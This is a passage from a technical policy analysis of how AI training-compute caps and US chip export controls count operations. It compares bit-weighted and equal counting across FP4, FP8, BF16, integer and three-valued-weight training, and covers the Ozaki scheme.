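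NVIDIA's A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. A lower tier of the controls covers some weaker chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only if the exporter meets further conditions. A chip with a TPP of 15,000 still needs a licence, although some accounts wrongly describe 21,000 as the limit below which chips escape the controls.

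The bureau names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a data-centre contractor, gives a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. The MI325X is therefore only 1% below the limit, and the H200 would be above it if its sparse figure were used by mistake. NVIDIA's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is too fast to qualify.

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips and confirm their TPP, memory and link speeds, so exporters can't rely on the datasheet alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security also asks for an explanation of any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. A treaty inspectorate could adopt this procedure whether or not its training cap weighted operations by bit length.

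The data-centre threshold took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to several data centres linked to work as one. The law firm's list of the rule's main changes does not include the 21,000 line. Twelve million TPP is the combined TPP of about 758 H100s or 333 B200s.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had also added up TPP across chips. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year under a special exception. The rule's threshold for AI models was 10^26 training operations, which, unlike TPP, were not weighted by bit length.

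### A training cap with the same weighting

To express a training run in FP16 terms, a regulator would multiply the operations in each format by their bit length, add the results, and divide by 16. A run of 4 × 10^24 FP4 operations then counts as

4 × 10^24 × 4 / 16 = 10^24

This run would just meet a cap of 10^24, but it would be at four times the cap if all operations counted equally. For an ordinary model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the extra operations are enough to double both model size and training data, from 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens to 183 billion and 3.7 trillion.

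The next table compares the two rules for a B200, whose peak speed doubles from FP16 to FP8 and again from FP8 to FP4. It assumes 40% utilisation in every format.

| Format | Operations allowed, equal counting | Chip-hours | Operations allowed, bit-weighted | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 10^24 | 309,000 | 10^24 | 309,000 |
| FP8 | 10^24 | 154,000 | 2 × 10^24 | 309,000 |
| FP4 | 10^24 | 77,000 | 4 × 10^24 | 309,000 |

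On such a chip, a bit-weighted cap is effectively a cap on chip-hours. Its main attraction for inspectors is that they can calculate an upper limit without knowing which formats the developer used. For the South Korean model A.X K2, for example, a single ceiling of 7.0 × 10^24 FP16-equivalent operations would replace the three ceilings.

Estimating the actual total is harder, since utilisation still depends on the format. DeepSeek-V3's chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in FP16 terms. Multiplying that capacity by the 39% utilisation its engineers measured gives the unweighted count, 3.7 × 10^24. The weighted count was 2.1 × 10^24, or 22% of capacity. To calculate the 22%, an inspector would need to know how much of the arithmetic was FP8, which bit-weighting seemed to make unnecessary.

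The drawback, as in Miotti's draft, is that the cap loosens as formats shrink. In practice, developers keep some steps in wider formats, which limits the effect. Suppose a run does 85% of its operations in FP4 and the rest in 16-bit formats, the same split as DeepSeek-V3 had between FP8 and wider formats. Each operation counts on average as

0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.36

The cap then allows 2.8 × 10^24 operations instead of 4 × 10^24. The 16-bit steps are 15% of the operations but 41% of the weighted total, so the developer would have a strong incentive to use a shorter number format for those too.

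The parties could compensate by lowering the cap. To hold FP4 training to 10^24 operations, they would have to set it at 2.5 × 10^23 in FP16 terms. But developers using chips without a fast FP4 mode, such as the H100, would have to stop at 2.5 × 10^23 operations in FP16 or 5 × 10^23 in FP8. A country with mostly older chips would be unlikely to accept that. Experiments with FP4 training are needed to determine whether a four-bit operation contributes only a quarter as much to training as a 16-bit one.

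### Whether the work is proportional to the bits

Some people defend bit-weighting as a measure of physical effort. This is accurate for moving data, since a 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory and bandwidth of a 16-bit one. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. By Lemieux and Overton's figures for 7-nanometre chips, reading 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory takes 350,000 femtojoules, or 87,500 for each 16-bit number. That is about as much as 150 BF16 multiply-accumulates with a 32-bit running total. Unless a chip reuses each number many times after reading it, data movement will take most of the energy.

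The arithmetic itself doesn't follow the bit length so closely. The same figures give the energy of a multiplication and an addition, in femtojoules:

| Multiply-accumulate | Energy | Relative to BF16 | Weight by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 inputs, 32-bit integer total | 70 + 30 = 100 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| BF16 inputs, FP32 total | 210 + 380 = 590 | 1 | 1 |
| FP32 inputs, FP32 total | 1,310 + 380 = 1,690 | 2.9 | 2 |

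By this measure, weighting operations by bit length overcounts INT8 operations by a factor of about three and undercounts FP32 operations, because multiplier size grows quadratically with bit length.

For very short floating-point numbers, bit-weighting can instead understate the energy an operation uses. Lemieux and Overton note that multiplication in narrow formats now takes so little energy that addition accounts for most of the total. Even if an FP4 multiplication took no energy, adding each product separately to an FP32 total would take 380 femtojoules, or 64% of the energy of a BF16 multiply-accumulate, whereas bit-weighting would count it as 25%. The real figure is probably lower, because chip designers can save energy by adding several products together before updating the wide total. Still, no simple power of the bit length fits all formats. Weighting in direct proportion is a compromise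 that anyone can calculate.

### Ambiguous bit lengths

For chips, the rule of taking the highest value resolves many disputes about bit length. The A100 has a mode that rounds 32-bit inputs to 19 bits. The TPP in this mode is 156 × 32 = 4,992 using the stored length and 156 × 19 = 2,964 using the rounded length, but the chip's TPP is 4,992 either way because its FP16 speed already gives that value. The rule can't resolve these disputes for a training run, because the run's operations took place in particular formats and someone has to decide how to count each one.

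Shared scaling factors raise the average size of a number in NVIDIA's FP4 to 4.5 bits, so an operation would count as 0.28 of an FP16 operation if bit length is measured by storage, and 0.25 if it is measured by the inputs to the multiplier. Weighting by bit length also increases the share of the count that comes from applying the factors. Sixteen FP4 multiply-accumulates are 32 operations of 4 bits, for a weighted count of 128. Suppose the chip then multiplies two 8-bit factors together and multiplies a 32-bit partial sum by the result. These two operations add 8 + 32 = 40 to the weighted count, an increase of 31%, compared with 6% if all operations counted equally.

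The American rule makes it easier to count operations on inputs of different lengths. Multiplying a 4-bit parameter by an 8-bit intermediate result counts as an 8-bit operation. However, a developer who shortens only one of the two inputs does not get a lower weighted count.

The weighting also gives odd results on chips whose speed doesn't double when the bit length halves. The GTX 580 was eight times as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, so its TPP is 51 at 32 bits and 13 at 64 bits. The Intel processor's speed exactly doubled, so its TPP is 7.7 at both lengths. The current B200 has the same peak speed for 6-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers. A developer who switched from 8-bit to 6-bit inputs on a B200 could perform the same number of operations in the same time and report a weighted total 25% lower.

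### Comparing unlike chips

In 2026, analysts of AI hardware made the more basic criticism that peak operations per second is no longer a good way to compare different kinds of chips. The measure worked while nearly all AI chips were GPUs or similar designs, because their real performance rose along with their peak. Well-tuned programs reach about 35 to 50% of peak, and others only 10 to 20%. If different designs reach different fractions of their peak, two chips with the same TPP can do very different amounts of work.

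Much of the difference comes from how quickly a chip can supply its arithmetic units with data. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly addresses this by pairing its 21,000 threshold with a limit on memory bandwidth, but that limit covers only DRAM, the separate memory chips that GPUs use. Groq's processors keep their data in memory built into the chip and can move 150,000 GB per second. They have no bandwidth to the stacked memory used by GPUs, so the limit would not count the on-chip bandwidth that makes them fast.

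Critics also argue that operations differ between chip designs. The South Korean company FuriosaAI builds a chip around tensor contractions, which generalise matrix products to arrays with more than two dimensions. The critics say an operation on this chip accomplishes more for each unit of data moved. That is a good reason not to judge the chip by its peak speed, but a weaker reason to doubt a count of training operations. A tensor contraction is still a set of sums of products, so a developer can count its multiply-accumulates as they would for a matrix product. Moving less data makes the chip faster without changing the number of operations.

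The criticism therefore matters most for hardware counts and limits on chips. A data centre at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold can perform 7.5 × 10^17 FP16 operations per second at peak. It would reach 10^24 operations in 31 days at 50% utilisation or 154 days at 10%, and an inspector who knew only the TPP couldn't tell which utilisation applied.

Some critics propose tracking each type of chip separately instead of using a single measure. APP already did this crudely with its factors of 0.9 and 0.3. A treaty body could do it better by having the laboratories that confirm a chip's TPP also run a standard training job on it and record the speed in each format. The results would go out of date as software improved, so the laboratories would have to repeat the tests. Inspectors would still need the theoretical peak as an upper bound.

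## Training in four-bit arithmetic: what a low-precision operation is worth

Counting all operations equally tracks capability only if an operation contributes about as much in any number format. Weighting operations by their number of bits tracks capability only if a four-bit operation contributes a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. Engineers can test both assumptions by training the same model on the same data in two formats and comparing the final loss, a measure of prediction error.

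### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter experiment

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports the best-documented test of four-bit training. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, its version of FP4, and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. By the simple formula, each run took 6 × 12 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

FP4 has only eight magnitudes, so its accuracy depends heavily on the scaling factor that each block of numbers shares. In MXFP4, the rival industry format, the factor must be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 3.1, the ideal factor is 3.1 / 6 = 0.52, but MXFP4 rounds it up to 1. The chip then stores 3.1 as 3, and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4's factors can fall between powers of two, so the chip can use one close to 0.52 and store the number as 6.

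A better format was not enough by itself. Training diverged, meaning that the loss shot up and stayed up, when the engineers put every linear layer (the layers that multiply by parameters) in FP4. They needed four further measures:

- **Wider formats for sensitive layers.** The first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks stayed in BF16, which is 16% of the linear layers. Attention's comparisons and the output matrix also stayed in BF16 or FP32, so FP4 covered at most about 84% of the operations.
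- **Random rounding of errors.** Ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2. Stochastic rounding turns it into 2 four times out of five and into 3 otherwise, which gives 2.2 on average. The engineers used it for the errors that the backward pass sends through the model, because small biases there add up over millions of steps.
- **Spreading out extreme values.** One very large number forces a large scaling factor on its whole block, and the small numbers round to zero. A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers with one another, so that (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying matching transforms to both inputs of a matrix product leaves the exact result unchanged.
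- **Square blocks for parameters.** The backward pass turns the parameter matrix on its side. With blocks of 16 by 16, each parameter rounds to the same value in both passes.

The transforms are matrix products too, and a rule that counts everything the chips execute would include them. In a layer of 5,120 by 20,480 parameters they add only about 0.1% to the operations, but the larger transforms in a later recipe add about 2%.

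The loss of the FP4 model stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. The benchmark scores hardly differed:

| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Common sense, average | 77.3 | 76.8 |
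| Coding, average | 59.5 | 56.7 |

Coding shows the only sizeable drop, 4.8% in relative terms, and that could be chance. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models three times each with an identical recipe, and the coding scores varied by about 6% between runs. The loss varied by less than 0.1%, so it is a much more sensitive measure of how much FP4 degrades a model.

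NVIDIA also found that switching only the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. The forward pass is a third of the work, so the switch moved only about 6% of the run's computation to BF16.

### An earlier theory: fewer effective parameters

Before these results, the main theory was that low precision makes a model behave like a smaller one. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula for the effective number of parameters:

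N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

The three P terms are the bit lengths of the parameters, of the intermediate results, and of the keys and values that attention stores. Each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. N_eff then replaces N in the usual formula for the loss:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants.

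The published constants include an offset in each exponent. At four bits throughout, the three factors are:

- parameters: 1 − e^(−4/2.67 + 0.30) = 0.70
- intermediate results: 1 − e^(−4/2.21 + 1.41) = 0.33
- keys and values: 1 − e^(−4/0.96 + 2.42) = 0.83

Their product is 0.19 at four bits and 0.83 at eight. A four-bit model with 8 billion parameters would therefore perform like a 16-bit model with 1.5 billion. To match a 16-bit model of its own size trained on the same data, it would need about five times as many parameters and operations.

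Kumar and colleagues measured compute as 6/16 × N × D × P, which weights each operation by its bit width, P. By that measure, the best format is the one with the most effective parameters per bit, and they put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits. They found four-bit training inefficient even though the formula counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula on 465 small runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and at most 26 billion tokens, and checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They simulated integer formats and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. In their floating-point tests, the formula's predictions were good until four bits, where integer and floating-point formats began to differ noticeably. They also warned that the constants were unlikely to apply to other models.

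Later work has mostly kept the idea of effective parameters and revised the numbers. *QuEST* (2025) used a better rounding method and found that four bits gave a better trade-off than any higher precision. If compute is proportional to bit length, a four-bit operation must then be worth more than a quarter of a 16-bit one. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses a saturating formula like Kumar's and includes the shared scaling factors in the bit length.

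*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that Kumar's formula fits low-bit floating-point runs badly, and proposes that a low-precision model has a limit beyond which more data makes it worse. Larger models and smaller blocks raise the limit. No theory yet explains the fitted curves well, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls the understanding of low-precision scaling "predominantly empirical".

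### Large models trained in FP4 and FP8

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 to train two much larger mixture-of-experts models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120.6 billion parameters, 12.7 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the other, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. In June 2026, NVIDIA believed the Ultra run was the largest successful NVFP4 training run to date.

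Neither report gives the share of operations in FP4, but the report on Super lists the format of each type of layer along with the model's dimensions. Those dimensions fit 40 layers of experts, 8 attention layers and 40 Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing all its tokens. A token passes through 22 experts per layer, each with two matrices of 1,024 by 2,688. Over 40 layers that is 4.8 billion parameters. The shared experts have another 1.8 billion and the Mamba input matrices 3.0 billion, for a total of 9.6 billion. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network in BF16, so about 8.2 billion of these were in FP4, which makes 49.2 GFLOP per token at six operations each. The same method gives the other rows:

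| Part of Nemotron 3 Super | Format | GFLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, shared experts and Mamba input matrices, first 85% of the network | NVFP4 | 49.2 |
| Mamba output matrices, first 85% | MXFP8, an 8-bit format | 6.8 |
| All of these matrices in the last 15% | BF16 | 9.9 |
| Attention's parameter matrices, router, and projections around the experts | BF16 | 4.2 |
| Output matrix | BF16 | 3.2 |
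| Two modules that predict further tokens ahead | BF16 | 9.0 |
| Attention's comparisons, at 8,192 tokens of context | BF16 | 1.6 |
| Total | | 83.9 |

In a model that NVIDIA describes as pretrained in NVFP4, about 59% of the operations are therefore in FP4, 8% in FP8 and 33% in BF16. The table assumes that the last 15% of the network has the same mix of layers as the rest, and leaves out the Mamba layers' running summaries, which add roughly 1%. Training on all 25 trillion tokens takes 2.1 × 10^24 operations under equal counting and 1.1 × 10^24 under bit-weighted counting. BF16 makes up 64% of the bit-weighted total.

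For Ultra, the same calculation gives about 63% in FP4 and a total of 7.1 × 10^24 operations, assuming its context length and Mamba output format match Super's.

FP8 is also still in use, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes an FP8 training framework. Beam was trained mainly in BF16. The large models of 2026 therefore have no common format, and a cap has to deal with four-bit formats, FP8 and BF16.

To estimate how much FP4 raised Ultra's loss, NVIDIA took copies of the model at three points in training, switched them to BF16 and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than theirs. This probably understates the effect, because the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in FP4 instead of using BF16 from the start. For the two earlier copies, the gap was slightly larger at the end of the BF16 training than at the beginning.

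Ultra's training also diverged twice. The first divergence, around 8 trillion tokens, happened because the engineers had begun adding up the output matrix's corrections in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time, and the small contributions from the extra prediction modules were lost to rounding. Returning to FP32 fixed the problem. The engineers never found the cause of the second divergence, around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, so FP4 arithmetic probably wasn't the cause.

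By the end of Super's training, the corrections for 7% of its parameters were exactly zero. In tests on a smaller model, FP4 produced about three times as many zero corrections as BF16 over the same trillion tokens, because it rounded tiny values to zero. The operations that compute a zero correction count in full but do not change the parameter at that step. The damage seems limited, because when the engineers switched a copy of Super to MXFP8 late in training, the loss improved but the benchmark scores did not.

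### Logging a mixed run

A developer could submit the Super table as a log, with a few more columns. For each kind of matrix product, an inspector needs its dimensions, the number of times it ran, the format in which the chip multiplied the inputs, and the format of the running total. The forward product and the two backward products need separate lines because a developer may switch the format of only one. If a format changes during the run, the log needs a new set of lines.

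The format in which a chip multiplies numbers can differ from the format to which they were rounded or in which they were stored. In DeepSeek-V4's later training stages, the software rounds the experts' parameters to FP4, then converts them to FP8 before multiplying. FP8 can represent the FP4 values exactly, so the conversion loses nothing. Someone counting from a log of stored formats would record these as four-bit operations, although the chips carry out eight-bit ones.

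*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) reports training with every block of the model in FP4, but the run simulated the format on NVIDIA A800 chips, which predate FP4 hardware. The software rounded numbers to values that FP4 can represent, and the chips multiplied them in a wider format. The simulation was so slow that the FP4 run used twice as many chips as the BF16 run. Such a run should get no discount under bit-weighted counting, because it had none of the speed of real FP4.

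The format of a finished model is even weaker evidence of the format used to train it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists versions labelled NVFP4 that NVIDIA compressed after training. Conversely, NVIDIA offers the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16, although it trained the model in NVFP4. An inspector who inferred the training format from the published files would be wrong in both cases.

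Compressing a trained model adds almost nothing to the operation count. Even at a hundred operations per parameter, rounding Ultra's 550 billion parameters would take 5.5 × 10^13 operations, less than a hundred-billionth of the number used to train it. But compression can affect capability. Kumar and colleagues found that it does more harm the longer a model of a given size has trained, and that eventually further training makes the compressed model worse. A training cap cannot be adjusted for this, because the developer still has the uncompressed original.

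### An exchange rate

The most direct evidence for an exchange rate comes from another of NVIDIA's 2025 experiments, in which engineers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in each of BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. When they trained the MXFP4 model for longer, it matched the NVFP4 model's loss after 1.36 trillion tokens in total. One NVFP4 operation was therefore worth 1.36 MXFP4 operations. Under every rule discussed so far, the two would count the same, or within 6% of each other if the scaling factors count towards the bit length.

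NVIDIA did not report how much longer the NVFP4 model would need to match BF16. But if one percentage point of loss costs 36% more data, a rough estimate is

operations needed, relative to BF16 = 1.36^(gap in percentage points)

This gives 1.36^1.5 = 1.6 for NVFP4, so each operation in that run was worth 1 / 1.6 = 0.63 of a BF16 operation. The next table applies the formula to other runs, including those by Agrusa and colleagues, who combined the best features of several FP4 recipes.

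| Run | Loss gap to BF16 | Operations needed to match BF16 | Value of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, MXFP4 | 2.5% | 2.2 times | 0.46 |
| 8 billion, NVFP4 | 1.5% | 1.6 times | 0.63 |
| 8 billion, NVFP4 with the combined recipe | 1.2% | 1.4 times | 0.69 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active), combined recipe | 0.8% | 1.3 times | 0.78 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.4% | 1.1 times | 0.88 |

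The last row is the least certain because the formula rests on a single comparison at around a trillion tokens, and Ultra trained on twenty times as many. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so making up a percentage point probably takes more data at Ultra's scale. If it took twice as much on a logarithmic scale, Ultra's operations would be worth 0.78 instead of 0.88.

These rates are averages over runs that mixed FP4 with wider formats, and subtracting the wider layers does not give the rate for FP4 alone. When Agrusa and colleagues put all of the 8-billion-parameter model's linear layers in FP4, even the combined recipe diverged after 300 billion tokens. No amount of further training would have matched BF16, so the exchange rate for pure FP4 was effectively zero. Short tests would have missed the divergence. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes settled only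 well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on.

Both counting rules can be compared with these averages. Equal counting gives every operation a weight of 1. Bit-weighted counting gives FP4 a quarter, but the 8-billion-parameter runs did about 79% of their operations in FP4 and the rest in BF16, so the average weight is

0.79 × 0.25 + 0.21 × 1 = 0.41

NVIDIA's NVFP4 run is worth 0.63 per operation. Equal counting overstates this value by a factor of 1.6, and bit-weighting understates it by a factor of 1.5. For Ultra, equal counting overstates the value by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, while bit-weighting gives an average of 0.48, which is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

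Counting operations equally is also more accurate than weighting them by bit width for FP8. Kumar's formula gives an eight-bit operation a value of 0.83 of a 16-bit one, compared with a bit weight of 0.5, even though the formula was too pessimistic about four bits. NVIDIA's FP4 recipe ended about 1.5% behind FP8 at 12 billion parameters and about 1.5% behind BF16 at 8 billion, which suggests that FP8 and BF16 are almost interchangeable.

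The value of an FP4 operation is still changing as training recipes improve. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that one addition to NVIDIA's recipe cut the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59%, in work covering models of up to 7 billion parameters. A treaty that fixed a weight of 0.63 for FP4 would soon be too generous to developers, since each operation would achieve more than its weight implied. Equal counting has the advantage that better recipes bring the true value closer to the weight of 1 it already uses.

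Counting operations equally in every format would change what developers choose. A developer with more chips than the cap lets it use would do best to train in BF16, which achieves the most per counted operation, while one short of chips would still prefer FP4. On a chip whose speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, the 8-billion-parameter NVFP4 run takes 0.41 times as long as the BF16 run and achieves 0.63 times as much, or about 1.5 times as much per chip-hour. The advantage is larger on NVIDIA's newer GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast as BF16 at peak.

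The estimate that seven unmonitored B200s would reach 10^24 operations in 15 months also needs correcting, because it assumed that every operation was in FP4. By the same figures, the cluster would need 1.6 × 10^24 operations and a little over three years to match a BF16 run of 10^24 operations using NVIDIA's mix of formats, compared with five years in BF16.

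## Integer arithmetic and other ways to compute the same matrix product

The training runs described so far multiplied mostly floating-point numbers. Developers can also train partly with integers, or rearrange a matrix product so that the chip performs more or fewer operations than the usual 2mkn. Whether integer operations count depends on the wording of the law.

### "Integer or floating-point operations"

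President Biden's executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It used the same phrase in its thresholds of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same phrase and also has a threshold of 10^26.

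The word "or" makes it slightly unclear whether integer and floating-point operations should be added together. A run with 6 × 10^25 of each has 1.2 × 10^26 in total but does not exceed 10^26 of either. Adding them is the more natural reading, since both texts describe a single "quantity of computing power". A drafter could remove the doubt by writing "integer and floating-point operations combined".

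The EU's AI Act defines only the floating-point operation, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value, which engineers don't count as an operation. Taken literally, the definition would count a multiply-accumulate that stores its result as three operations instead of two. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this in practice, because their 6 × parameters × tokens formula doesn't count assignments.

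Multiplying two integers and adding the product to an integer total involves no floating-point numbers, so on a plain reading it doesn't count. However, the Act describes a floating-point number as an integer of fixed precision scaled by a power of a fixed base. Training software often stores a number such as 0.75 as the integer 96 with a shared scaling factor of 2^−7, which fits that description. With a scaling factor of 0.0059 the number would not fit, although the chip would do the same work. A developer could therefore point to its scaling factor to argue that a run falls outside the law.

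The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule has the broadest definition of an operation. Its entry 4E091, in the Federal Register (2025), covered the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more "operations", defined as "mathematical operations" used in training. Developers had to count the operations needed for every step, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The rule's example, a model with a single layer, yields the 6ND formula.

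That total is too high for a single-layer model, which has no earlier layer to send errors back to. Its backward pass needs only N multiply-accumulates, so the total is 4ND. The drafters evidently intended to use the standard figure for deep networks.

Consider a run with 20% more operations than the relevant threshold, of which 85% are in INT8:

| Text | Operations counted, as a share of the threshold |
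|---|---|
| Executive order and California's law | 120% |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 120% |
| AI Act, if scaled integers count as floating-point numbers | 120% |
| AI Act, if they do not | 18% |

The American chip controls also count integer operations. A chip reaches their threshold of 4,800 TPP at 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second.

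### One-bit and three-valued weights

BitNet, a design Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, reduces each weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) to −1 or 1. A later version also allows 0. Multiplying an input by one of these values amounts to adding, subtracting or skipping it, so no actual multiplication is needed.

Take the weights 0.8, −0.1, −1.1 and 1.0, whose average size is 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 and rounding, with −1 and 1 as the limits, gives 1, 0, −1 and 1. If the inputs are the integers 50, 20, −30 and 10, the chip computes

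50 + 0 + 30 + 10 = 90

and multiplies once by 0.75, which gives 67.5. The original weights would have given 81. The model learns to work with such rough values because the rounding takes place throughout training.

Much of the training still uses floating-point numbers, however. The software keeps every weight in a wider format and makes a new rounded copy for each forward pass. It keeps the originals because a typical correction is far too small to turn a 0 into a 1, so many corrections must add up before a rounded weight changes. The backward pass computes the errors and corrections in floating point, treating the rounding as if it had not happened. The optimiser, which applies the corrections, also uses floating point, as do normalisation and attention's comparisons.

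A chip built for three-valued weights would need these operations per parameter per token:

- Forward pass: one integer addition, instead of a multiplication and an addition.
- Errors for the layer before: one floating-point addition, because this product also uses the rounded weights.
- Correction for the weight: a multiplication and an addition, because this product combines inputs with errors and neither is three-valued.

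That makes four operations instead of six, and three of the four involve floating-point numbers. Skipping the zeros would save more. Current GPUs have no circuits for three-valued weights, so developers usually train these networks by running ordinary 16-bit products on the rounded values, and the chips execute all six operations.

### A coefficient of 0.16

Heim and his co-authors wrote in their study for the Commission that BitNet could reduce the coefficient in the 6ND rule to as little as 0.16. Their derivation starts from published energy figures for a model with 30 billion parameters:

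- Ordinary FP16 model: 5.21 for multiplications + 2.45 for additions = 7.66
- BitNet: 0.06 for multiplications + 0.14 for additions = 0.20

The ratio is 38.3, and 6 / 38.3 = 0.16.

The study gives these figures in picojoules, which can't be right for single operations. A BF16 multiplication on the same generation of chip uses about 0.21 picojoules, a twenty-fifth of the study's 5.21. The figures would make sense as joules for a forward pass over about 500 tokens. The unit error doesn't affect the ratio.

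The larger problem is that 0.16 measures energy, while the 6 it replaces is a number of operations. If energy set the coefficient, the coefficient for INT8 training would also drop, to about 1, because an INT8 multiply-accumulate uses about 0.17 times the energy of a BF16 one. But the same study recommends counting FP32, FP16 and FP8 operations equally, even though their energy use also differs greatly.

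The ratio also comes from running a finished model rather than training one, and a footnote in the study describes the result as an estimate of inference compute. Running a model takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so the matching coefficient would be 2 / 38.3 = 0.05. The ratio doesn't cover the backward pass, which is two-thirds of the work in training and keeps most of its floating-point arithmetic. The study also cites savings from 8.8 to 38.8 times, so the training coefficient could be anywhere between 0.68 and 0.15.

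The choice matters for real models. In 2025 Microsoft released a three-valued model with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens:

| Counting rule | Operations per parameter per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 6 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Executed on a current GPU, using 16-bit products | 6 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Executed on a chip built for three-valued weights | 4 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
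| The same, floating-point operations only | 3 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Energy ratio | 0.16 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a run of 10^22 operations or more needs approval. Only the energy ratio would exempt this run. Microsoft reported that the model performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size, so a 97% discount would also be hard to defend as a measure of capability.

In the same passage, Heim and his co-authors give better advice, which is to calculate the "actual operations performed" for such networks. This brings the coefficient back to about 6 on current chips. Even on ideal hardware it would be 4, or 25 times their figure.

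Counting what a chip executes becomes harder if the inputs are also limited to two values. A chip can then pack 64 weights into one 64-bit word and 64 inputs into another, compare the two words with one logic instruction, count the matching bits with a second and add the result to a running total with a third. These three instructions replace 64 multiply-accumulates, or 128 ordinary operations. An inspector who counted instructions would report about a fortieth of the usual total, and a developer could argue that comparing bits isn't arithmetic.

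### Building a precise product from INT8 products

The Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012, has the opposite effect on the count. It splits each high-precision number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds the results. Later versions use INT8 pieces, which lets scientists do 64-bit calculations on chips designed for AI.

The principle works in decimal too. To multiply the row (1,234, 2,105) by the column (3,012, 1,520), split every number after its second-last digit pair. The row becomes (12, 21) hundreds and (34, 5) units, and the column becomes (30, 15) hundreds and (12, 20) units. Every piece now fits in INT8, and four short products replace the long one:

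- hundreds × hundreds: 12 × 30 + 21 × 15 = 675
- hundreds × units: 12 × 12 + 21 × 20 = 564
- units × hundreds: 34 × 30 + 5 × 15 = 1,095
- units × units: 34 × 12 + 5 × 20 = 508

Putting them back together gives

675 × 10,000 + (564 + 1,095) × 100 + 508 = 6,916,408

which is exactly the answer that the original numbers give. Leaving out the last product would change it by only 0.007%, so programs often skip the smallest ones.

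Splitting each number into s pieces gives s² products, or s(s + 1)/2 after skipping the smallest. An INT8 piece holds seven binary digits and a sign. The next table assumes that the numbers in a row or column are similar in size; otherwise the scheme needs more pieces to keep the small numbers accurate.

| Format imitated | Significant binary digits | INT8 pieces | INT8 products, after skipping the smallest |
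|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| FP32 | 24 | 4 | 10 |
| FP64 | 53 | 8 | 36 |

A matrix product that nominally takes 10^18 operations in FP64 therefore takes 3.6 × 10^19 in INT8. A newer, 2025 version of the scheme works with remainders after division and needs only about 15 products for FP64. This cuts the number of operations executed by more than half, and the result is equally useful.

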